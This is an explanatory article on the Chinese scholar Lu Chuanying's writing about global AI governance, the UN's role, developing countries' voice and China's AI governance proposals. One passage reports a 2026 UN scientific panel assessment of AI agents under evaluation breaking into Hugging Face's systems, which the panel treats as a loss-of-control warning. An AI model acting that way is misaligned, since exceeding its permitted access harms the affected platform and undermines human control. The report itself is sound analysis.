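# Lu Chuanying on global AI governance and China's role in multilateral forums

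## Who is Lu Chuanying, and what has he written on AI governance?

Lu Chuanying (鲁传颖) is a Chinese scholar of international relations who writes about how states should govern cyberspace and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. He is a professor and vice dean at Tongji University in Shanghai. Before that he worked for years at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), a foreign-policy think tank under the city government.

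Lu's recent work is on global AI governance, meaning the rules, standards and institutions through which countries try to manage a technology that crosses their borders. This governance includes questions such as which tests a powerful system should pass before release and whether armies may let software choose targets. No single treaty covers all of this, and several groups of states have set up overlapping forums for it. Lu argues that the United Nations should be at the centre of the rule-making, that developing countries need a real say in it, and that China's proposals serve both goals.

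### Career

Lu studied computer science before taking a master's and a doctorate in international politics, and held visiting fellowships at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and at Oxford, according to *Lu Chuanying*, an undated staff profile from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS). The profile also lists his two posts at SIIS, where he ran the research centre on the international governance of cyberspace as its secretary-general and was deputy head of the public policy and innovation institute. *Dr. Chuanying Lu*, a visiting-fellow page from CASSIS at the University of Bonn, still listed him at SIIS in May 2023, as did his byline on an essay of 23 January 2024 in the collection *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance* (2024).

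By November of that year he had moved to Tongji University, which identified "Professor Lu Chuanying" as deputy director of its Research Base for International Governance in Cyberspace when he attended a conference that month (Tongji University, 2024). He moved at some point in the preceding ten months. Feng Shuai, a Russia specialist and one of his co-authors, now holds his old post at the SIIS cyberspace centre (Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, *Feng Shuai*).

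Lu is also a non-resident fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, a position he held by October 2023. The centre's profile of him, *LU Chuanying*, is an uncertain source for dating his career because its heading lists his Tongji professorship while the paragraph underneath still places him at SIIS.

### The forums and the vocabulary

Most of Lu's writing on AI since 2023 responds to a handful of meetings and documents, nearly all from a few months of that year.

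- **18 July 2023.** The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI, at which Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a new regulatory body within the UN, as Lu, Tian and colleagues (2023) recount in *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence*.
- **18 October 2023.** Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative ("the Initiative"), the Chinese government's statement of principles on AI.
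- **October 2023.** Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the "UN advisory body"), which gave its final report in September 2024.
- **November 2023.** Britain hosted the first of the AI safety summits at Bletchley Park, and other governments have continued the series under other names.
- **Every year.** Shanghai hosts the World AI Conference, China's main stage for proposals on AI governance, where Xi spoke at the opening in July 2026, as Chen and Gu (2026) describe in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*.

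China proposed its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in 2025. A Tongji law scholar writing in Shangguan News's *Four Questions of the Times on AI, and How China Answers Them* (2026) described its founding in Shanghai as a leap from principles to institutions. Xue Lan, a senior professor at Tsinghua, wrote in *Global AI Governance: Current State and Opportunities* (2026) that the field as a whole moved from forming consensus to building institutions in 2026.

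In *multilateral* governance, governments negotiate and decide; in the UN General Assembly, each has one vote. *Multi-stakeholder* governance also includes companies, engineers and civic groups, which is roughly how the internet's domain name system is run. China has generally preferred the multilateral model for cyberspace because it puts the state in charge, while the United States and its allies have tended to defend the multi-stakeholder model. In practice the two mix. The Initiative calls for active multi-stakeholder participation, and ends by supporting talks on a new AI institution within the UN.

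*Global South* means developing countries as a group in world politics. China counts itself among them, and Lu and his co-authors call it a "representative of non-Western and developing countries". But China is also one of the two leading AI powers, so its interests won't always match those of a country like Djibouti.

*Small circles* (小圈子) is a pejorative Chinese political phrase for groups of allied states that make rules without other countries. Their members would normally call them partnerships of like-minded countries.

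The last term is hard to translate because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", as in a system that does no accidental harm, and "security", as in protection against attackers or the defence of the state. In the English version of Lu's January 2024 essay, the translator writes "safe and orderly development" in one sentence and "security is the premise of development" in the next, using both words for *anquan*. Someone reading only the English might take the first for a remark about engineering and the second for one about national defence. Lu sometimes clarifies the meaning with an adjective. In the same essay, "international *anquan*" refers to military AI and autonomous weapons, and "technical *anquan*" to the difficulty of setting standards. Where he uses no adjective, an English quotation partly reflects the translator's choice between "safety" and "security".

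### From cyberspace to AI

Lu spent most of his career studying hacking and the disputes it causes between states. The China-US Focus archive page *Lu Chuanying* holds eight short articles he wrote for English-language readers between January 2015 and July 2022. They cover cybersecurity or the technology dispute between Beijing and Washington, with topics such as the Sony hack, attacks on banks, and the release of the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou. His academic work from those years is on the same subject, and includes a 2020 article in the journal *Survival* on stability in cyberspace and a joint 2022 paper for the Carnegie Endowment on how China and the United States should handle public accusations of cyber attack.

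One early exception was a 2018 article in Chinese by Lu and John Mallery, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treated AI governance as a *regime complex*, political scientists' term for a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body in charge. Its readers were academics, and it appeared more than four years before ChatGPT made the topic popular.

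His main statement on AI is the SIIS report *建构人工智能发展的国际规则*, whose Chinese edition is dated October 2023. That edition names the institutes' international communication centre on its title page, and SIIS also put out an English version, so the report was clearly meant partly for foreign readers. It argues that China should help to write the international rules on AI and bring a developing country's perspective to them. Lu is listed first of seven authors, followed by Tian Li of Peking University and five people from SIIS, two of them interns. The chapters are unsigned, so no passage can be attributed to Lu alone, and a notice at the front warns that the views "do not necessarily reflect the institutional positions".

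Lu repeated some passages of the report under his own name, so they can be tied to him more closely. His January 2024 essay for the website China Social Sciences Net explains and praises the Initiative for a Chinese audience. It lists five Western arrangements that he considers exclusive, including AUKUS (the pact between Australia, Britain and the United States) and the US-EU Trade and Technology Council. All five had appeared in the report three months earlier, as had the observation that developing countries lack the motivation and awareness to take part in rule-making. On these points, it seems fair to treat the report as Lu's own view.

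Lu again wrote for a domestic readership in a Chinese-language essay on AI as a "strategic technology", meaning one that affects everything, matters greatly and decides who wins. He argues that a great power has to stay in the leading group, and that safety and governance are part of winning the contest. In 2024, Zhang Luyao and Lu published a more specialised article in the Journal of Strategy and Decision-Making on the role of companies in the militarisation of AI.

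Fifteen institutions, including Tongji, jointly produced the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024) and launched it at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Tongji reported that its experts were deeply involved in the writing and that Lu attended the closed-door meeting where the report was released, but it did not name him as an author, so the report should not be listed among his works.

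Lu also still writes about cyberspace governance. In *Security Dilemmas, Evolutionary Order of Cyberspace, and the Chinese Solution*, an article from October 2025, he asks, much as he does about AI, how states with competing interests and different models of governance could still build a stable and just order online.

Lu's statements from 2026 are short and vary considerably with the audience. He was measured at the Shanghai Forum, an academic conference. Lu (2026), in *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition*, said that forecasts of artificial general intelligence are mostly too optimistic. He described the American approach as centred on models and the Chinese one as driven by applications, and thought the two might converge. In June, People's Daily Online (2026), the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, quoted him in an article criticising American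 talk of a Chinese AI threat. He called such campaigns a tool of "decoupling" that also protects the market share of American firms. The two positions are compatible, but neither alone gives a balanced picture of his views.

On 25 July 2026 Lu attended a seminar in Chengdu on AI literacy, held under the name of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, and spoke to a reporter afterwards. According to Sichuan Guancha's *Tongji University's Lu Chuanying on Raising Citizens' AI Literacy* (2026), he said that the key was to build the principle of *puhui* (普惠), benefit for everyone, into strategies for AI development. He said governments should coordinate the work and pay for more of it, but individuals also have a duty. For example, a parent whose child is hooked on video games should first improve their own AI literacy and then teach the child to use the technology sensibly. The brief interview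 is about education and has no bearing on who should write international rules, but it does show him applying the idea of inclusion within countries as well as between them. His use of the word *puhui* proves little, since it is standard official vocabulary and Xi had used it at the World AI Conference earlier that month.

### Think tanks and official policy

How far Lu speaks for the Chinese government depends on what scholars in his position do, and much of that work is not made public. Ministries commission studies from them. They also write short internal reports that officials pass upward, and a senior leader who finds one useful may write a comment on it, which is a considerable honour. For example, one international relations scholar's profile at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences lists projects for the foreign and commerce ministries, more than ten prizes for internal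 reporting and a report that earned a comment from the central leadership.

Universities do this work too. Fudan University's staff page *CAI Cuihong* (2022) has a banner describing the host institute as a "Key Cooperative Research Institute for Policy Studies" of the Foreign Ministry for 2025 to 2027. Lu may therefore have stayed close to government when he moved from a think tank to a university.

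Some scholars help with diplomacy directly. Fan Yang, a lawyer at Xiamen University, advises the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, on UN negotiations, according to GCSP's *Dr Fan Yang*. Fan also joins Track 2 dialogues, in which experts from rival countries meet without their governments, and Track 1.5 dialogues, which some officials also attend.

Lu fits this pattern. The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies credits him with research projects for the same ministry and regulator, and with a seat on a China-EU working group on the digital economy and cybersecurity. The Center for International Security and Strategy says he co-founded a roundtable on military cyber stability. Officials probably hear his views, and he probably has a good idea of theirs. It is unclear whether they act on his advice, and neither institution claims that his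 projects led to any policy.

The timing doesn't show whether Lu's group influenced the Initiative either, since the report on international rules and the Initiative both date from October 2023. Both support a larger role for developing countries. Lu's group may have contributed ideas to the drafting, or may have known in advance what the Initiative would contain. Both texts may also have taken phrases that Chinese diplomats had used for years, which is the explanation that assumes the least.

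The Initiative opposes "exclusive groups" without naming any country. Lu's essay on it names the United States and Britain and lists the arrangements he considers exclusive. Chinese officials may well agree with every item, but the list is Lu's, and quoting it as the Chinese government's position would be a mistake.

Scholars also differ in how they read the official text of the Initiative. China Social Sciences Net published Lu's essay on it in a series with others. Lang Ping, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, sees its main purpose as preventing risks. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, reads it as an attempt to balance security and development. Lu emphasises Western monopoly over the rules and the countries shut out of making them. None of the three criticises the Initiative. Chinese scholars who write publicly about a text with Xi's name attached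 have some freedom to choose what they emphasise, but very little to disapprove.

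## Why does Lu want the United Nations to lead, with a larger voice for developing countries?

Lu's case for the UN is mostly about who writes the rules. The fullest version is in the October 2023 report, where Lu and colleagues argue that AI's effects cross borders, so humanity has to face the risks together. They see a widening gap between the governance the technology needs and what sovereign states can deliver. They also think American and European governments use rule-making to keep their lead in technology and industry, so rules drawn up by a few rich states will serve those states. They want the UN to be the "main stage" because, in their view, only the UN represents everyone.

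They have one good example of UN leadership working. In 2021, 193 states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI produced by UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. None of the Western-led arrangements they list has nearly as many members.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that rule-makers favour their own interests, which is plausible but not specific to the West. The Chinese edition says the United States, Britain and the Netherlands are trying to monopolise *zhudaoquan* (主导权), roughly "dominance" or the power to lead. It later uses the same word for what China should strive for. The English version keeps "dominance" for the West but gives China "the initiative". Lu's group evidently doesn't object to a state leading on the rules, provided that it works through the UN and includes developing countries.

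### An atomic energy agency for AI

In June 2023 Guterres said he would support an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Lu and colleagues saw this as a sign that the UN wanted to move beyond stating principles and set up "a more binding regulatory agency". They thought this might become the basic structure for all future international rules on AI.

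They don't explain what the inspectors would inspect, or who would have to let them in. A trained AI model would be harder to track than uranium, which is bulky and leaves traces, because anyone with a large enough disk can copy the model. The nuclear bargain is also very unequal. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept full inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the sites they choose. If the agency's board finds a violation, it can go to the Security Council, where those same five, including China and the United States, have a veto. An AI agency built on this pattern could bind Djibouti much more tightly than either of the two leading AI powers, which would be at odds with an argument that begins with fairness.

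### What the four principles ask of China

In the last chapter, Lu and colleagues offer advice to Beijing. They set out four principles under the English acronym MSDP, for the "multilateral and stable development of AI for all people".

"AI Governance by UN" recommends that China make rules inside the UN through wide consultation, while protecting the development interests of poorer countries. Specifically, China should help to agree the Global Digital Compact, a UN text on digital cooperation, at the 2024 summit, and negotiate a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Both are recommendations in the Chinese edition, but the English reads as if China were already doing the first and had promised the second.

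"AI for Development" argues that China should put the economic and social progress of the Global South first, share what it has learned from smart cities, healthcare, education and farming, and help other countries enter the AI industry. According to the paper, this practical involvement would bring influence over the rules, because a country with a place in the supply chain has bargaining power.

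"AI for Stability" focuses on the major powers. It recommends that China hold regular talks with the United States, Europe and Japan to find common ground and prevent miscalculation, and suggests that China could set up standing dialogues on AI safety with Washington and London, none of which requires the UN. As a precedent, it cites a February 2023 conference in The Hague, where more than 60 countries, including China and the United States, signed a statement on the responsible use of military AI. Earlier, it complains that the Western geopolitical agenda limited that conference because Russia was not invited. Both points may be fair, but the authors seem more willing to accept the exclusion of some countries when China is included.

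The fourth principle appears in English as "AI Implication by Private Sector", presumably a slip for "application". Under this principle, China should develop AI applications using private firms' knowledge and resources, and consider what its own AI companies want from international rules. The authors hope these companies will become "the main force in international rulemaking", and they say openly that big technology firms are the main beneficiaries of the industry. This is hard to reconcile with the rest, because a small state with no AI companies would have nobody to send to talks among multinationals, although it has a vote in the General Assembly.

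### Who speaks for developing countries?

Lu and colleagues give two causes for the weak voice of developing countries. The first is that many of these countries are behind in AI, and their governments lack the motivation and awareness to take part in rule-making. They "should quickly awaken", in the words of the English edition. The second is that rich countries set the standards, and everyone else has to accept them while getting little share of the gains.

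Some of developing countries' apparent lack of motivation may be a sensible response to exclusion, because a ministry that sees no chance of changing a rule has little reason to pay for a delegation.

Their remedy gives China the central role. They say it should coordinate the positions of developing countries, understand their core concerns, "organically integrate their positions with the Chinese stance", and express the result in negotiations. They don't say what happens when those positions conflict with China's, or how a country could decline to have China speak for it.

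Developing countries have their own negotiators. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. That is the size of the Group of 77, their main caucus at the UN. China works closely with the caucus, which usually issues its statements in the name of "the Group of 77 and China". As that wording suggests, China is an ally of the group. Its much greater resources make it a useful one, but this is a weaker role than "main representative" of developing countries, as Lu's group describes China.

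China also has a commercial motive. In the passage on helping the Global South, Lu and colleagues say China should pay particular attention to "potential markets such as Southeast Asia and the Middle East". The offer is still useful to poorer countries, which need suppliers and welcome cheap ones. But a supplier would like its customers to build everything on its systems, which would make it harder for them to switch suppliers when they want to.

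In *A Divided South*, a report for the 2026 World AI Conference, the Chinese scholars Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang of Fudan University credit China with providing affordable infrastructure and open models that others can download. They add that technological dependence and rules on cross-border data still need to be weighed case by case, and they recommend contract terms that prevent lock-in.

Cai and Guan also doubt that the Global South is a single group. They classify most African Union members as wanting AI for farming, health and schools but having little infrastructure to run it on. The Southeast Asian states have middling capacity and prefer soft regional guidelines that leave them room to manoeuvre between the big powers' rules. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have markets or money, and want to shape rules themselves. Pacific and Caribbean island states mostly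 borrow their rules from UNESCO, Europe or regional organisations. Cai and Guan don't expect these groups to become a united "third pole" any time soon. They think looser cooperation on particular matters, such as affordable computing power and data in local languages, is more realistic.

The two regions Lu's group singled out, Southeast Asia and the Gulf, are among the better-equipped parts of the Global South, so the regions that interest China most as markets are not those that most need a representative. Lu could reply that his group told China to learn what developing countries want, which would be unnecessary if they all wanted the same thing. Even so, learning about disagreements doesn't settle them, and a single representative has to choose which demands to press.

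### What the UN has built since 2023

In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN advisory body measured the exclusion that Lu and his colleagues complained about. It compared the membership of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven of the UN's 193 member states were party to all of them and 118 were party to none. The first figure overstates the problem, because one of the initiatives was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, and no country outside the G7 could have been party to it. The second figure is stronger evidence that Lu and his colleagues were right about exclusion, since most of those 118 countries are in the Global South.

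The advisory body proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, and a fund and a network to build capacity in poorer countries. It thought states might need an agency with the power to inspect if the risks grew, but it didn't propose one. The General Assembly set up the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025.

The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. One is Song Haitao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. On 1 July the panel published a preliminary report covering seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. It warned that it may be too late to act on a risk by the time the evidence is clear,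 according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later. Governments, companies, academics and civic groups met there for two days, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). By November, new co-chairs were preparing the second dialogue, and the Center on International Cooperation urged them in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) to use the panel's work as a guide.

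In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined a real case in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that humans could keep more capable agents under control. It added that a local failure could spread across national borders, and that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. These conclusions support the first step of Lu's argument much better than anything available to his group in 2023. However, the UN remains far from the agency they hoped for, since the panel can publish an assessment but can't order a company to change anything.

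Lu seems not to have commented publicly on either the panel or the Dialogue.

### A seat at the table and what it's worth

Even if every country gets a seat, each still needs people who can judge what is being discussed. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in all of Africa, against more than 4,400 in the United States. Private investment in AI came to 344.7 billion dollars worldwide in 2025, of which 285.9 billion was American and 12.4 billion Chinese.

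They also describe a mismatch central to Lu's proposal. Developing countries are most vocal in the General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding, and have the least influence where rules have practical effect, such as in technical standards bodies, export controls and bilateral technology deals. Moving the discussion to the UN would give these countries a larger voice in it, but not necessarily more influence over the technology. Getting a country's name onto a document is easy, as Cai and Guan put it, but real inclusion means being able to evaluate a model, supervise a government purchase or build a dataset.

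Lu's best answer is that his group never relied only on seats for developing countries. "AI for Development" is a plan for building capacity, and UN texts can help before countries have that capacity. Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji, in *The Global AI Governance Process with the UN as "Main Channel"* (2026), collect cases of countries using UNESCO's recommendation. Tanzania drew on it for its national AI strategy, the Southeast Asian states listed it as a source for their regional guide, and Colombia's constitutional court cited it when ruling on judges' use of generative AI. None of them had to adopt it, but a government with few specialists benefits from a ready-made text that it had some part in approving.

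Jiang and Jiang support a leading role for the UN, which makes their list of its weaknesses more persuasive. No single department is in charge of AI, mandates overlap, and most of the instruments are voluntary. Getting so many states to agree means leaving out sensitive issues, so the panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military AI. The UN can produce binding law when enough states want it, as it did with the convention on cybercrime in December 2024, but that took five years from when the Assembly decided to draft one, which is a very long time in AI.

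The United States is the larger obstacle to UN leadership. It sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, and China led the second that July. But in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that Washington rejected any attempt by international bodies to centralise control of AI. UN rules that don't reach American companies would leave out most frontier AI development.

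The 2023 report's principle of stability among major powers partly answers the concern that the UN is slow. If Beijing and Washington can settle the dangerous questions between themselves, the UN can take more time over the rest. This might well be quicker, but it would leave the most important decisions to two governments, and the UN's other 191 members would learn of them afterwards.

### One centre or many?

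In a 2018 article, Lu and John Mallery analysed AI governance as a regime complex, which by definition has no single body in charge. Five years later, his group wanted the UN at the centre, which is a little at odds with that analysis. Lu may have changed his mind, or he may have meant the article to describe how AI governance works, not how it should work.

Other writers see the regime complex as a goal. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that governing AI will require several institutions with different memberships, and that adapting existing bodies will usually make more sense than founding new ones. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* goes further and recommends expanding the scattered system rather than consolidating it, and giving poorer countries better access to standards bodies. Better access would address Lu's complaint about exclusion without putting the UN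 at the centre.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if "main stage" means a modest role, like the one Jiang and Jiang describe when they call the UN the "main channel". In their definition, the UN would connect the other institutions and keep their rules compatible, but would not have exclusive control. Lu could accept that with little change to his position. His group recommended working through the European Union, APEC and bilateral talks, and even thought that competition between national regulators would help produce a global consensus. The UN's own AI work is also spread across many bodies. Jiang and Jiang cite a 2025 count of 729 AI projects run by 53 UN entities.

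The hope that one binding agency would become the basic structure of the whole system doesn't fit a regime complex. Neither does the objection to small circles, because clubs with limited membership are normal in a regime complex. Lu and colleagues praise China for promoting AI rules in BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, both of which leave out most of the world, so their objection to Western groupings can't just be that they're small. Their better reason is that some states try to pass off a small circle's consensus as international rules. And the BRICS leaders' 2025 statement on AI did put the UN at the core of global governance.

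But a rule written by a small group of countries can still suit countries outside it. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019. The G20 drew on them for its own principles the same year, and China, as a G20 member, accepted those.

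## What does Lu say China's own proposals add?

Xi announced the Initiative at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing, attended by countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The official English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by the Chinese Consulate General in Sydney, makes eleven proposals in well under a thousand words.

Most of China's proposals would be uncontroversial in Brussels or Washington. China proposes that AI should stay under human control and that developers should make it easier to explain and trace. It calls on governments to protect privacy, prevent discrimination, set up ethics reviews and test systems according to how risky they are. It also calls on countries to work together to stop terrorists from misusing AI, and on major powers to be careful with military uses.

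The other proposals are more recognisably Chinese. Anyone supplying AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or meddle in another state's affairs. Every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its "social system". The Initiative also opposes "unilateral coercive measures", the usual Chinese term for sanctions and export controls. The United States had tightened its controls on advanced chips the day before the Initiative was released. The last proposal is to give developing countries a larger voice and support UN discussions on an institution to govern AI.

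The foreign ministry's Chinese text is a little sharper than the English. It adds that suppliers should accept the jurisdiction of other countries' laws. It also objects to using an *advantage* in AI technology to manipulate opinion, which is directed at whoever leads in the field. The English phrase "social security" can be misread as meaning pensions, but the Chinese means the security of society.

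ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* called the document's timing striking because Britain was about to hold its summit and the G7 was working on its own AI rules. It read the lines on disinformation and interference as Beijing airing its grievances. Lu presents the document as an appeal on behalf of developing countries, which is compatible with ChinaTalk's reading.

### Three claimed differences from the West

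In his January 2024 essay, Lu says the Initiative is both distinct from Western approaches and superior to them, and gives three reasons.

Lu's first point is that the Initiative puts people at the centre. He traces this to *minben* (民本), an old Chinese idea that the state exists to serve the people. He says the Initiative also draws on Western thinking about human rights while criticising the habit of using rights as a weapon. The Initiative itself uses the phrase without any of this background. The G20 principles that China accepted in 2019 had already called for "human-centred" AI.

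Lu writes that AI must respect individual rights and also serve the common good, but the clause he is explaining mentions only "the rights and interests of humanity", and the Chinese wording is just as collective. The difference matters because a government could plausibly claim to respect humanity's interests while treating particular people badly. The Initiative does address individuals elsewhere, where it protects personal privacy and opposes discrimination, but Lu's version of the central principle is more liberal than the original.

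The second reason is opposition to small circles. Lu sorts the five arrangements he objects to into defence, industry and values.

| Arrangement | Members | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI Partnership for Defense | The United States and more than a dozen partners, including Japan, Israel and Singapore | Exchanges on military use |
| AUKUS | Australia, Britain, the United States | Joint military technology, alongside nuclear-powered submarines |
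| Trade and Technology Council | The United States and the European Union | Common approaches to standards, trade and risk |
| US-India AI Initiative | The United States and India | Research and business links |
| Freedom Online Coalition's task force on AI and human rights | Drawn from a coalition of about 40 governments, including Ghana and Kenya, with outside experts | Advice on human rights |

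Lu says all five are extremely exclusive and competitive. He thinks they turn global governance into a tool for keeping a technological lead, which worsens the risks of AI because nobody builds a mechanism for everyone.

Some examples are weaker than others. Two are military, and no country, including China, opens its defence research to a rival. The Indian one is a research programme with the world's most populous developing country, so it's hard to see how it shuts out the Global South. The Trade and Technology Council is a better example. When two huge markets agree on a standard, exporters elsewhere have to meet it, and the council also had a working group on export controls.

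The essay oddly leaves out the G7, which had published a code of conduct for AI developers less than three months earlier. That code would have supported Lu's argument better than the submarine pact the essay cites, because seven rich countries wrote it for companies that sell to the whole world.

The Initiative's objection is also narrower than Lu's. Its English version opposes exclusive groups formed "to obstruct other countries from developing AI", which a group that discusses human rights doesn't do. Lu extends the objection to groups that make rules without everyone present, which is a reasonable complaint but not one the Initiative makes.

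The third reason is equality for developing countries. The Initiative's text supports Lu here, as it includes the phrases he quotes, "equal rights", "equal opportunities" and "equal rules". He argues that assistance would make poorer countries more able to take part in governance, and that a more open process would give them a place to do so. However, the Initiative doesn't specify any sum of money, number of training places or amount of computing power, and an equal right to develop AI is of little use to a country that can't buy the chips.

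Lu first argues that the Initiative is different, but then writes that its purpose is to find common ground, not to be different, and that it corrects and supplements the Western approach. The second account is more convincing. An article on Fudan University's website likewise describes China's stance as largely consistent with other international texts, but distinctive in its opposition to ideological divisions and its respect for each country's own path of development.

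### A guide to action

Lu also makes three claims about the Initiative's practical value, and calls it a "guide to action" as well as a vision.

According to Lu, one thing China's proposals add is that they cover the whole life of an AI system. In his account, "ethics first" applies at the design stage, fairness during research and development, and "AI for good" once the product is in use. Tests graded by risk apply at every stage. This is a sensible way to organise AI governance, since a flaw in the training data can show up years later, when a hospital is using the system.

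But Lu assembled the scheme himself. The Initiative never mentions a life cycle, and its clauses don't fit his stages very well. The fairness clause includes the application of products, which Lu assigns to a different principle. The "AI for good" clause is about international law, terrorism, armies and how countries develop AI. UNESCO's recommendation, which China had already adopted, does explicitly cover every stage of the life cycle.

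Lu next claims that the Initiative offers concrete steps for carrying out principles that countries have already agreed on. His main example is the UN. He writes that China clearly proposes to keep the UN in a leading role and supports discussing a new institution there. The Initiative's text includes only the support for discussion, which commits China to very little. It leaves open who would belong to the institution, what it could do and who would pay for it.

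Lu's reading fit the direction of Chinese policy. The declaration from the World AI Conference in July 2024 supported the UN as the "main channel" for governance, which is close to the position Lu had attributed to the Initiative six months earlier.

Lu's other example is ethics. He says the Initiative provides for guidelines beforehand, and for review and accountability during and after. It does ask for all of these, but not in that order, and it doesn't say who is responsible for them. UNESCO went further in practice by producing a method for checking how ready a country is to apply UNESCO's recommendation. That method would help a ministry looking for a first step more than the Initiative would.

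Lu's third and last point is that the Initiative shares China's experience of developing AI in a safe and orderly way. Lu explains the philosophy behind this: a country needs security to protect what it has gained, and development to keep up with the technology it is trying to govern. The Initiative does give the two equal emphasis, but it doesn't describe any Chinese experience. By October 2023 China had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The Initiative doesn't mention any of them, though other governments might well have wanted to know how they were working.

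Lu also praises the Initiative as a non-binding, open framework that sets only a bottom line and lets each country adapt it. A guide can be non-binding, but it should tell people what to do next, and a bottom line alone doesn't do that.

In November 2023 Gao Lin, a director at China's internet regulator, suggested using the Initiative at home to steer the writing of technical standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. Abroad, the Initiative has mostly served as a statement of position. China (2025) submitted the text to a panel of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development two years after Xi announced it.

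### The clause Lu passes over

The second of the eleven proposals concerns sovereignty. Lu's essay surprisingly doesn't mention it, though it would help his argument. A small country often has little control over a foreign AI company whose staff and servers are elsewhere. A rule that suppliers must obey and answer to local law would protect that country against both American and Chinese firms.

The clause opposes using AI to interfere in a country's "social systems and social order", and a government could also use those words against a foreign chatbot that discusses its political prisoners. Lu may have left the clause out to present the Initiative as being about inclusion, or simply for lack of space.

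Larry Catá Backer, an American law scholar, translated the essays by Lu and the others on his blog and commented on them. He thinks the American, European and Chinese frameworks work in much the same way: each power tries to spread its norms abroad, and those norms also act as a barrier that protects its own system from the others. On this view, the sovereignty clause is the barrier. Backer's comparison also somewhat weakens Lu's contrast between a self-interested West and a China that speaks for everyone.

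Lu says the Initiative will work alongside three earlier Chinese programmes, on development, security and civilisation, towards a new international order. Asia Pacific Initiative's *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives* (2023) also grouped it with those three. Xi added another, on global governance, in September 2025. *Conflicting views* (Khodachek and Leksyutina, 2026), a favourable article in the state-run China Daily, treats that addition as a new stage in the series and more than a diplomatic slogan.

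### From a conference to an organisation

China's proposals have become more concrete at the World AI Conference. In July 2023 the UN's industrial development agency launched a global alliance on AI in manufacturing there. The 2024 declaration followed, and in July 2025 China published a thirteen-point action plan on matters such as computing infrastructure, data, energy use and standards.

At the same meeting Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. CCPIT's supportive article *Why China's AI initiative is critically important* (2025) reports that he criticised fragmented AI governance and warned that a few countries or companies might monopolise the technology. Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) reports that officials presented the organisation as a response to the Global South's call to close the intelligence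 divide. Backer (2025) noted that the idea had been developing in public for some time, and pointed to a foreign ministry document from September 2024.

The founding members signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened. It creates an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Guterres attended the ceremony. China thus founded an institution outside the UN less than three years after the Initiative had supported talks about one within it.

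Xinhua lists the new body's priorities as building AI skills and capacity in developing countries, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role. The body isn't a regulator, and Xinhua adds that membership won't place unnecessary limits on anyone's AI development. This makes it easy to join, but also means it does nothing about the lack of binding rules that worried Lu's group in 2023.

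Xi made China's promises more specific in his speech at the conference. He offered 5,000 training places over five years to people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Southeast Asian states (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Spread across more than a hundred countries, that is fewer than ten places per country a year. The number is small, but it would make a noticeable difference to a ministry with only two people who understand AI.

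### Lu on the new organisation

*Why Did China Propose a World AI Cooperation Organization?* (Lu, 2026), a two-paragraph piece for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao, describes the organisation as a new multilateral platform that responds to developing countries' demand for capacity. Lu says China became one of the leading countries in AI through its own hard work and is therefore a model for the rest of the Global South.

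In 2024, Lu contrasted China and the West on their principles and on who makes the rules. He now contrasts their technology, saying that China offers open-source development and lightweight models while the West offers closed models, control and monopoly. He thinks the Chinese approach naturally suits poorer countries.

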